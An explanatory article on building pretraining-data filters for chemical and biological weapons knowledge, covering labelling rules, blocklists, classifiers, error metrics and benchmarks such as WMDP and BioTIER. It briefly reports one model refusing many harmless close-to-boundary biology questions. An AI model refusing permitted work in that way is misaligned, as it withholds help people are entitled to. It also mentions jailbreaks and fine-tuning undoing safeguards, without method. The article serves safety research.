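# Turning a written definition of hazardous knowledge into a working data filter

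## What a hazard filter does and how its errors are counted

A hazard filter removes text from a language model's training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. It is applied to the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text, much of it from the web, from which the model learns most of what it knows. The developer starts with a hazard definition, a prose statement of which knowledge the model should not have, usually about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Because a corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far more than experts could read, software has to decide which ones to remove. The texts it removes never quite match the texts the definition covers, and this mismatch is called boundary drift.

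Several developers filter in this way. OpenAI used its moderation tool and safety classifiers to remove CBRN material from GPT-4o's training data, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company reused those filters for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and kept only about half of several biology datasets. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" without further detail. The filtering described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers sexual material and personal data, and detection tailored to individual harms is still to come.

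In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed the statements developers had made by then about filtering and found no precise account of what they filtered, how, how much, or with what success. *Deep Ignorance* is one of two studies from August 2025 that are far more open. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus. Their filter looked for biology related to biological weapons, using a blocklist (a list of words whose presence flags a document) and, in some versions, a trained classifier.

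In the other study, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six kinds of detector for CBRN text and compared most of them on test documents written by a language model. They then trained models from scratch on data filtered with one of the detectors, alone or in combination.

### Why remove text before training

The more familiar safeguard comes after pretraining, when a developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model. Users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the O'Brien study, motivates filtering the pretraining data with the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help to an attacker if it never learned the dangerous material.

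The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cannot recall the copies people download. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on text they choose). O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of such training, often fewer.

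Developers have also tried to make trained models forget hazardous knowledge, which is called unlearning. One reason Chen and colleagues give for filtering instead is that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content without damaging the model's other abilities.

Filtering is one layer of protection among several, and it has limits. OpenAI does most of its safety work after pretraining because it holds that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. A filtered model can still use dangerous text that somebody pastes into the conversation. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used about $80 of computing to restore what their filter had removed. They tested protein sequence models much smaller than a leading language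 model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as practical obstacles. The value of filtering depends on whether the filter removes the right text, because a model can still learn from anything the filter misses.

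### Where the filter sits

A developer can filter data at more than one stage of training. The first is pretraining, where the volume of text rules out any tool that needs much computation per document. Many developers then add a shorter stage on selected data, called "annealing" or "midtraining". O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material. Because a stage like this is a tenth of the size, a developer can use a slower, more careful tool. It is also richer in science, so a crude tool would remove more harmless biology. In one version of their filter, the team used the blocklist in both stages and added the classifier only in annealing.

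Checks on live conversations are a separate safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time to block uses of concern, and exempts some users from them. A live check evaluates a request and its answer together, while a training filter evaluates a document without information about who will read it. Developers can adjust a live check at any time, but must train the model again to correct a training filter's mistakes. However, a live check protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

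### From the definition to the removed set

A written hazard definition becomes a working filter in several steps, and part of its meaning can be lost at each one. The developer first turns the definition into labelling rules, which people or models apply to example documents. The developer then uses these examples to build a tool, which in most cases gives each text a score. A threshold on the score determines which texts are deleted, and these texts make up the removed set.

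The first step, turning the definition into labelling rules, may be the hardest. A hazard definition usually covers information that would give somebody uplift, meaning added ability to cause harm. Labellers cannot observe uplift, so the rules have to name things they can see on the page, such as the topic, the amount of technical detail or the presence of instructions. Such rules can miss a text whose danger isn't visible on the page, for instance one that supplies the only step missing from another publication. They can also catch material found in every textbook. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test prompts built on a graded definition of biological risk, has a narrow top tier of topics for exclusion from training data. Its permitted tier includes high-level or commonly known information about risky topics. Under a definition of that kind, a single subject can include both permitted and excluded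 material, so a rule based on subject alone will mislabel some documents.

A written definition is easier to apply to protein data than to web pages. Every sequence in the corpus that Maiwald and colleagues filtered belongs to an identified organism, so a rule such as "proteins of human-infecting viruses on an official control list" can be applied almost entirely by database lookup. Web pages carry no such identifier, so somebody has to judge them. Even for proteins, the team built five nested versions of the filter. The narrowest removed only proteins from the listed pathogens, and the widest removed all viral proteins plus anything in the corpus that resembled one.

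The judged examples are the seed documents, some hazardous and some harmless. They represent only the kinds of text that somebody thought to collect. If every hazardous seed is a journal article in English, the tool has no examples of hazardous forum posts or hazardous pages in Korean. The harmless seeds matter just as much. A hard negative is a harmless text that closely resembles hazardous ones, such as a vaccine paper about a dangerous virus. Without hard negatives, the collection gives the tool little information about where the boundary between hazardous and harmless text lies.

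The developer then chooses a tool. A blocklist flags texts only by the words they contain. A classifier is a trained model that scores each text on whether it belongs to the hazardous class. It will use any feature that separates the two sets of seeds, including vocabulary or page layout. A model grader is a language model that labels or scores texts against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. It can work from the rubric with few or no seeds, which seems to shorten the process, but the developer still needs labelled documents to check whether the grader applies the rubric as intended.

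After scoring the documents, the developer picks a threshold. Chen and colleagues removed every document above a chosen score and treated the choice as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. No threshold is correct in itself, because the choice depends on which kind of error the developer would rather make. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove some harmless documents so that fewer hazardous ones would get through.

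The last step, deletion, also requires a decision about how much to remove. Most filters drop whole documents, so they must either keep all of a long manual with one bad page or delete its harmless pages too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they report that this reduced the unwanted ability as much as dropping documents did, with less harm to the model's other abilities. A developer can also reduce the amount of data in a category rather than delete it all, as OpenAI did with its biology datasets.

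Losses early in the chain are hard to detect at later stages. Suppose a team tests its classifier on documents that its own labellers marked, and the classifier agrees with the labels almost perfectly. This shows that the classifier follows the labels, but the team would get the same result if the labelling rules already differed from the hazard definition.

### Counting the errors

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless text that it removes, and a false negative is a hazardous text that it leaves in. The counts below are invented examples for a corpus of a million documents.

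| | Meets the hazard definition | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Kept | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the filter removes, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed texts that are hazardous, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all texts that meet the definition, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

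The low precision may look like the mark of a bad tool. It isn't, particularly. This tool removes only 1% of the harmless documents it sees. But harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to one, and 1% of a huge number swamps 90% of a small one. If $r$ is recall, $b$ the base rate and $f$ the share of harmless texts wrongly removed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

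Cutting $f$ tenfold, to 0.1%, would still leave more than half of the removed material harmless. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not a useful measure here because a filter that removed nothing would score 99.9%, higher than the 99.0% for the tool in the table.

Researchers often compress precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

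$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and in the table it is 0.15. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same tool catches 900 of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10 of the harmless ones, so precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.94. An F1 score therefore means little without the mix of documents behind it, and this applies to the scores Chen and colleagues used to compare their classifiers. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which a developer who fears missing a hazardous document far more than losing a harmless one has no reason to do.

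Published figures need the same care. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 98% recall and 44% precision that removed over 8% of the training data. If that precision held on the corpus, roughly 3.5% of all the training text would be hazardous, which seems too high for general web text. The 44% probably comes from a test set with a much higher share of hazardous documents, and the filter's precision on the corpus is probably lower.

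Precision is easy to check on the real corpus by reading a sample of the removed documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar audit of a general safety classifier, which that project used to mark documents for added commentary rather than to delete them. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including safety data sheets and domain-registration records. Both of the audit's samples came from text that the classifier had already scored as fairly harmful, so the audit did not count false negatives among lower-scored documents. Recall is harder to measure because the missed documents are scattered through everything the filter kept, and at a low base rate a reader could go through thousands of pages without finding one.

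### WMDP and the use of proxy knowledge

To measure a filter's errors in public, researchers need hazardous examples they can safely share. Most use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the Center for AI Safety made with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* gives a count of more than 4,000, which is from an earlier release.) At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost over 200,000 dollars to make.

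The questions deliberately avoid truly sensitive knowledge, because a public collection of it would help attackers. They instead test proxy knowledge, which is a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. The makers removed anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers assessed the publication against American export controls.

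Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the test probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The multiple-choice format also has a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The documents that come with WMDP's questions matter more to someone building a filter than the questions do. Li and colleagues made WMDP to test unlearning, so they needed text for a model to forget and text for it to retain. In biology, the "forget" set consists of papers that the question writers drew on, 24,453 documents in the copy that O'Brien and colleagues used. The "retain" set holds about 60,000 general biology papers. In cybersecurity, Li and colleagues built both sets from keyword searches of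 GitHub, then used a language model to grade the "forget" passages and kept only the most relevant.

Filter builders have used the biology papers as ready-made seed documents, both hazardous and harmless, although nobody designed them for this. A paper is in the "forget" set because a question writer used it, which doesn't mean an expert found that it gives uplift. When the makers assembled the "retain" set, they used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the questions. This kept the two sets clearly separate for unlearning, but it also removed many papers that would have made good hard negatives.

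## From a written definition to labelling rules

WMDP's biology papers count as hazardous because a question writer drew on them. A developer that wants labels to follow its own definition of hazard has to write rules for the labellers, and published definitions are too short to serve as rules. For example, Chen and colleagues set out to remove harmful information about CBRN weapons. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, refers to knowledge or abilities "that could enable harm in the biological domain". Companies' safety frameworks are a little more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model reaches when it gives a non-expert "material uplift" towards a CBRN weapon, beyond what public research and tools already offer. According to the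 review, the framework doesn't define how much uplift is material. The threshold also applies to a finished model, which people can test, while a labeller has only a page of text to judge.

### Why uplift is not a property of a single text

A harmless example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a guild of stage magicians asks a developer to keep its secrets out of a language model, and they settle on this hazard definition: knowledge that would enable an untrained person to reproduce a professional stage illusion, beyond what introductory magic books already teach. Let $p(r, K)$ be the chance that a reader $r$, with a collection of texts $K$ at hand, manages to stage the illusion. The uplift from one more document $d$ is

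$$u(d;\, r, K) = p(r,\, K \cup \{d\}) - p(r, K)$$

A filter has only the document $d$ to work with, but whether $d$ is hazardous also depends on the reader and on what else the reader has.

A labeller with a few minutes per page can't reliably judge how much the page would help someone, because that depends on what the person starts with. To build a stage illusion, a carpenter who makes sets may need only a sketch, while a teenager may fail even with full plans, and a professional who already performs the illusion gains nothing from them. Researchers who measure uplift from AI models address this by comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also separated writing a plan from scratch from improving an existing one. In chemistry it found no scientific uplift, but practical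 help with improving a plan came close to the level that the framework treats as material. Even laboratory trials can be hard to interpret. *BioTIER* describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant uplift overall, though there were signs of it on some subtasks, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that it had limited power to detect a difference.

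Measuring uplift against what else is available causes a stranger problem. Suppose a thousand web pages explain the same illusion. Each page adds nothing for a reader who has the other 999, so its uplift is zero. A labeller who took the definition literally would keep all thousand pages, and the model would learn the illusion. The guild couldn't fix this by defining "available elsewhere" as available outside the training data. Most of a pretraining corpus is public web text, so nearly everything in it would still count as available elsewhere, and almost nothing would count as hazardous. The only solution is to stipulate $K$, for instance as a particular list of books.

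Some documents provide uplift only in combination. Suppose one page gives the angles of a set of mirrors and another gives the lighting plan. The reader's chance of success is zero with either page alone and 60% with both. The lighting plan's uplift is therefore 0 for a reader without the mirror page and 0.6 for a reader who has it. Deleting either page would be enough, but a filter that evaluates documents one at a time can't apply a rule like "delete one of these two".

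The closest evidence on whether a model will make up for removed text by learning from permitted text comes from protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a model that was trained without viral proteins and then fine-tuned only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Fine-tuning improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins enough to close 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. On a second set of viral measurements, it closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model stayed ahead when given the same fine-tuning, so the permitted data replaced only part of what the filter had removed.

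Published criteria sometimes mention uplift but then rely on features that a grader can see in the text. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how language models handle requests for information, includes a criterion for dual-use content. A response fails if reading it would leave a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal". Nobody measures this, but the criterion also lists signs that a grader can look for, most of which concern how detailed the response is. Examples include methods named precisely enough to narrow a search, and partial recipes that teach something even if they don't work as written.

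### Working one definition into rules

The guild's definition can become a set of rules in six steps. With each step, the rules get easier to apply but move a little further from the definition.

**Subject.** Labellers first need to know which texts to consider. If the subject is everything a stage illusion relies on, it includes optics, lighting and carpentry. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, handles the same problem by separating hazard-specific knowledge from enabling knowledge, the general science that the hazard depends on. It has 304 hazard-specific test items and 138 enabling ones, within a scheme of eighteen classes. The guild decides to keep enabling knowledge in the corpus and have labellers consider only texts that discuss an illusion. This rule keeps the optics textbooks, but it also keeps the page of mirror angles if that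 page never mentions magic.

The definition concerns reproducing an illusion, so the rules cover only texts that explain how to build, prepare or perform one. This excludes reviews, biography and ticket listings, which make up most writing about stage magic.

"Explains the method" is too vague about the level of detail required, because one labeller will count a hint and another will want full plans. The guild instead requires the text to state the working principle and also give dimensions, materials or the order of actions. An experienced set builder might need only the principle, so the rule misses some text that would help one. Labellers can't build every cabinet to test the instructions, so the guild tells them to assume the instructions work, which means the rule also catches some that don't.

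**Availability elsewhere.** The guild names ten introductory books. Anything those books explain is permitted in any amount of detail, and labellers check an index instead of guessing what is common knowledge. If a new edition adds a chapter, whatever that chapter explains is permitted too.

The guild makes an exception for accident reports, which sometimes describe a trapdoor or a harness precisely to prevent further injuries. Readers can learn as much about the trapdoor from a report as from a manual, so this exception deliberately departs from the definition. A developer that exempts vaccine research or safety guidance from a real hazard filter is making the same kind of choice, and should record it as a deliberate exception.

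**Borderline examples.** Rules in the abstract leave labellers unsure at the edges, so the guild adds decided cases.

| Text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review that guesses, correctly, that a mirror hides the assistant | Keep | States the principle, but no dimensions, materials or order of actions |
| Complete instructions for a trick in one of the ten books | Keep | Available elsewhere |
| Accident report with a diagram of a trapdoor | Keep | Exception |
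| Patent for a folding cabinet, with measured drawings and no mention of magic | Keep | Outside the subject |
| Novel in which a character builds an illusion, with measurements | Remove | The rules make no exception for fiction |
| Forum thread in which twenty people each supply one detail of an illusion | Remove | Labellers judge the whole thread as one text |

The patent and the accident report contain exactly what the definition was meant to withhold. The guild has accepted this boundary drift before anyone has built a tool. Real documents will include cases that the table doesn't cover. People also tend to revise their criteria as they grade, and rulebooks of this kind grow. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators were 300 pages long when they leaked in 2021.

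### BioTIER, a graded definition of biological risk

The fullest public attempt to do this for a real hazard is *BioTIER*, a collection of 542 prompts for language models that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in July 2026. The prompts are divided into three risk sets. The Catastrophe Avoidance set, the narrow top tier, has 249 prompts that a model should refuse for all general users. The Biomedical DURC set has 149 prompts on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse, and the makers would let verified scientists have these answers. The Related Biology set has 144 prompts that a model should always answer.

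Fifteen subject experts with doctorates wrote all the prompts by hand. Each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of expert review. The team then checked which topics had too little coverage and wrote more prompts to fill the gaps, which went through the same review.

Each set consists of themes, and one subject can appear in all three sets. For the history of biological weapons, technical records from past programmes are in the top set, historical release experiments are in the middle set, and diplomatic history and policy debate are in the permitted set. The sets also don't match official lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. Only 82 of the 249 prompts in the top set concern a listed agent, compared with 92 of the 149 in the middle set. A rule that flagged listed agents would miss two thirds of the most dangerous prompts and catch most of those the makers would open to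 verified scientists.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* labels ten of the 24 themes in its Related Biology set "close-to-boundary". These themes contain sixty harmless questions on risky topics, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those left by an infection, and serve as hard negatives. Models with strong safeguards have trouble with them. Of the 52 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the prompts in the two upper sets, 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any model. Its mistaken refusals clustered in the close-to-boundary themes. The paper attributes this to judgement calls at the edge of risk and suggests that a better definition of the boundary would help.

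The writers varied the wording so that keywords wouldn't reveal the correct label. Some prompts are a single sentence and others run to several paragraphs. Some ask directly, others place the request within a research scenario, and some deliberately omit the organism's name. But Related Biology prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than those in the other sets, mainly because of the close-to-boundary themes. A classifier trained on these prompts could therefore do quite well by learning to label long, practical questions as dangerous.

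*BioTIER* tests whether models refuse questions, so a developer would have to adapt it considerably to label documents, which supply information rather than request it. The obvious way is to check whether a document contains a substantive answer to a question of the kind in the top set. *BioTIER* already uses a similar check on models' responses, in which three language models vote on whether the requested content is present. They count partial answers and ignore accuracy. Under that standard, half a sentence might be enough to flag a long review article, so the developer would need a rule on how much detail counts and another for documents that are mostly harmless.

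Some prompts don't match any single document. In one published example from the top set, the user asks the model to collect public reports of past attempts, work out why they failed and plan something better. The reports are news and history. The request is dangerous because it combines them, so labelling each report separately can't capture the danger.

The middle set poses a different problem. A training filter can't make exceptions for verified scientists, so the developer must keep the material for everyone or delete it for everyone, unless it is willing to train two models. The makers recommend deleting only the top set. A developer that also deletes the middle set, because it can't verify the users of an open-weight model, is using a much broader definition and should expect to lose more ordinary virology. The makers also acknowledge that sorting prompts into sets required subjective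 judgement about risk thresholds. The collection is a useful source of rules and borderline cases, but with 249 prompts in the top set, it is far too small to represent all the hazardous material on the web.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Two labellers with the same instructions may work differently, one applying the written rule whatever they think of it and the other giving their own judgement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. Descriptive labels are a kind of opinion survey, and the differences between labellers are part of the result. A filter meant to follow a definition needs prescriptive labels. Many datasets fit neither type because their creators never decided which they wanted.

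In an experiment on hate speech, sixty crowd workers in Britain, split into three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

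Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if labellers assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The first row implies that $P_e$ was about 67%, so the observed agreement of 74% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

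The labellers in the last row had a definition and an instruction to be objective, but they agreed no more than the people who were simply giving their opinion. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. A developer that gives its labellers one sentence about "harmful information" is probably collecting opinions too. The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one. Biologists judging papers may also share more background than crowd workers judging insults.

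The meaning of agreement between annotators depends on whether the labels are prescriptive or descriptive. With prescriptive labels, a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, and the developer can find out which and fix it. With descriptive labels, a disagreement may be an honest difference of view, and the developer can't use a κ score to distinguish that from carelessness.

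High agreement on prescriptive labels is good evidence that labellers read the rules in the same way, but not that the rules match the hazard definition. Labellers told to remove every text containing the word "mirror", for example, would agree almost perfectly. Labellers can also agree because they share an assumption that the rules never mention, which is a risk when they all come from one laboratory or field. Raw agreement, like overall accuracy, can mislead when hazardous texts are rare, because two people who mark everything as harmless agree every time. Consensus after discussion, the method behind *BioTIER*, is different from independent agreement, because reviewers who can rewrite or drop disputed items will always end up with a set they agree on.

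Labellers can make their decisions easier to check by noting the reason for each one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which builds on the prescriptive approach, observes that labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label back to its rule. If the guild's labellers had written "accident report" next to each text they kept for that reason, the guild could later drop the exception and relabel only those texts.

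Descriptive annotation can still serve as a check on the rules. A developer could give a few hundred documents to specialists who have never seen the rules, ask them which would help somebody cause harm, and compare their answers with the rule-based labels. The specialists can't observe uplift either, but where they agree with one another and not with the labels, the rules have most likely drifted from the definition.

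### When a database can draw the boundary

Developers hardly need labellers for some data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) looked up the organisms behind nearly 50 million protein sequences in a public classification and in a database of which viruses infect which hosts. It defined six nested sets of proteins and trained models without four of them.

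| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus any protein that closely resembles a viral one | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team used the two narrowest sets, human-infecting viruses on official control lists and influenza A, only for testing. Anyone with the same databases and similarity cut-off would draw the same boundaries, so agreement between labellers isn't an issue. The team still had to make corrections by hand, because nine entries on the control lists had no automatic match in the classification, one match was false, and three hantaviruses that cause disease in people had no human host on record.

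The boundary precisely defines a subject that is only loosely related to danger. The host rule applies to whole families, so if one member infects people, the filter also removes relatives that infect only animals. The widest filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, more than four fifths of the proteins it removed. But a bacterial or plant toxin stays in the corpus unless it resembles a viral protein.

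The effects on the models didn't closely match how dangerous the viruses were either. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for roughly 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, counting only families with at least twenty test sequences. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so there was the most ability to lose in that family. Across the test sets, the loss was greatest for human-infecting viruses that are not on the control lists. The team says that it measured ability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this type.

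*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type of data is expected to contribute to worrying capabilities in a model trained on it. This is closer to what a hazard definition is about, but somebody has to estimate the contribution, which takes judgement that a database lookup avoids. Mistakes in that judgement could matter a good deal. In the protein experiments, removing some virus families from a mid-sized model's training data had little general effect on the families that stayed in. If that holds for other data, a model will learn a dangerous category that the rules miss almost as easily as if there were no filter.

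## Keyword blocklists

A developer can decide which protein sequences to filter out by looking up names in a database. The closest equivalent for ordinary text is a blocklist. Searching for the listed words takes almost no compute, and anyone who has the list can see exactly why the filter flagged a document. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, observes that keyword matching removes specific facts or historical events more easily than abstract concepts, which need a trained model. Uplift is an abstract concept, so a developer using a blocklist has to find words that serve as proxies for it.

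### How one list came together

O'Brien and colleagues built their list from WMDP's "forget" papers, the biology papers behind its questions. They set some aside for testing and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read the other 15,231. They asked it for technical biology terms that would rarely appear outside scientific writing, such as names of organisms and laboratory methods, but didn't ask that the terms be connected with danger. The prompt excluded common English words and anything the COVID-19 pandemic had made familiar, including "lockdown" and "coronavirus".

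In a second pass, the same model classified each term separately as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. A term passed if it matched any item on a list of risk categories, which the team withheld from publication. General biology terms were supposed to fail.

The third step scored each term by comparing how often it appears in the proxy papers and in general biology papers, with a cut-off of 0.4. The paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of this score. One is the percentage of proxy papers that contain the term, divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it. The other is the share of the term's occurrences that come from proxy documents, which is at least 40% for every term on the final list.

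Suppose a term appears in 40 proxy papers and 60 general ones. Under the second description, it scores 0.4 and just passes. Under the first, it fails with a score of about 0.004, which is 0.26 (40 as a percentage of the 15,231 proxy papers) divided by 60. The first description can't be literally right, because a term that appeared in more than 250 general biology papers could never pass, even if every proxy paper contained it, and yet "bioinformatics" is on the final list. The second is more plausible, but anyone rebuilding the list would have to guess which formula was used.

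The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two. (The paper gives the threshold as "more than two" in one sentence, but as two elsewhere.) The team published a random sample of 100 terms. Some are the names of obscure viruses and proteins that hardly anyone outside a laboratory would write. Others are more ordinary, such as "bioinformatics", "memory b cells", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies". One is a brand of DNA extraction kit. A university page advertising a bioinformatics degree and mentioning a lecturer's work on memory B cells would contain two of the terms and be flagged.

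Such terms got through because the frequency test compared biology papers only with other biology papers, and no step counted how often a term appears on ordinary web pages. Only the second pass assessed risk, and it assessed words rather than the documents that contain them.

### Test results

The team tested the list on two sets of documents. The first contained WMDP texts not used to build the list, and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The second set added web pages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

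| Test documents | Recall | Precision | Share of harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP texts and rewrites | 98.02% | 58.28% | about 53% |
| The same, plus web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% | about 69% |

The larger set has 10,809 proxy documents and 19,521 harmless ones. At 98.21% recall, the list flagged about 10,616 of the proxy documents. At 44.02% precision, it must have flagged about 24,100 documents in all, of which some 13,500 were harmless:

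$$\frac{10{,}616 \times (1/0.4402 - 1)}{19{,}521} \approx 0.69$$

The 69% figure makes the list look worse than it is. The added web pages, which Llama 3.3 70B labelled, all came from pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Every harmless page among them therefore counts as a false positive, and every proxy page counts as a success, which slightly raises recall. The second row gives no information about hazardous web pages that the list misses.

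Even 53% is a very high error rate, but most of the harmless documents in that test were biology papers. The list flagged only 8.42% of documents in the pretraining corpus, where most pages have nothing to do with biology. It seems fairly good at distinguishing biology from other subjects but poor at distinguishing hazardous biology from harmless biology.

The web pages give a rough idea of the list's precision on real text. Llama classified 11% of about 75,000 flagged pages as containing proxy knowledge, even with instructions to count borderline cases. If those pages are typical, nearly nine in ten web documents the list flags don't meet even a generous version of the definition.

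The 98% recall also needs careful interpretation, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. Scientific papers are also thousands of words long, so they have many chances to contain two of 6,178 terms. The rewritten versions were not much harder to catch, because the prompts for the articles and lectures told the model to keep all technical terminology. Forum posts that explain the same thing in a few plain sentences would be a much better test, but the team didn't include any.

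### Removing documents or passing them on

A developer can delete every document the blocklist flags, or use the list as a first stage that takes little compute and let a classifier decide which flagged documents to delete. O'Brien and colleagues tried both. Deleting every flagged document removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the later annealing stage. The table gives average scores on two sets of questions derived from WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on four general tests.

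| Filter | Proxy knowledge | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone in pretraining, then blocklist and classifier in annealing | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both stages | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The blocklist alone lowered the proxy score as much as any version with a classifier, and it lowered general ability by about half a percentage point. Adding the classifier appears to improve results on the general tests. Part of this improvement may be noise, because most of the rise above the unfiltered model comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

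Running the blocklist before the classifier saves a modest amount of computation. String search runs on ordinary processors, and the team considered its computation negligible. The classifier read only the 8.42% of the pretraining corpus that the blocklist flagged, which took about 0.2% as much computation as training the model. Reading every document would have taken around 2.6%, assuming that flagged documents are of typical length, so the blocklist saved roughly 2.4%. Building the two-stage filter and running it throughout took 0.83%, mostly to produce labelled examples for the classifier. A developer who deletes every flagged document without classifying it avoids nearly all of that too. The blocklist would save far more if the second stage were a much larger model than this classifier, such as a big language model.

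In a two-stage filter, the classifier runs only on documents the blocklist flags, so it can clear harmless ones but can't catch hazardous ones the blocklist missed. If a list catches 60% of hazardous forum posts and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the filter removes 54%, and improving the classifier can't raise that above 60%. This is a good reason to make a first-stage list broad and accept low precision.

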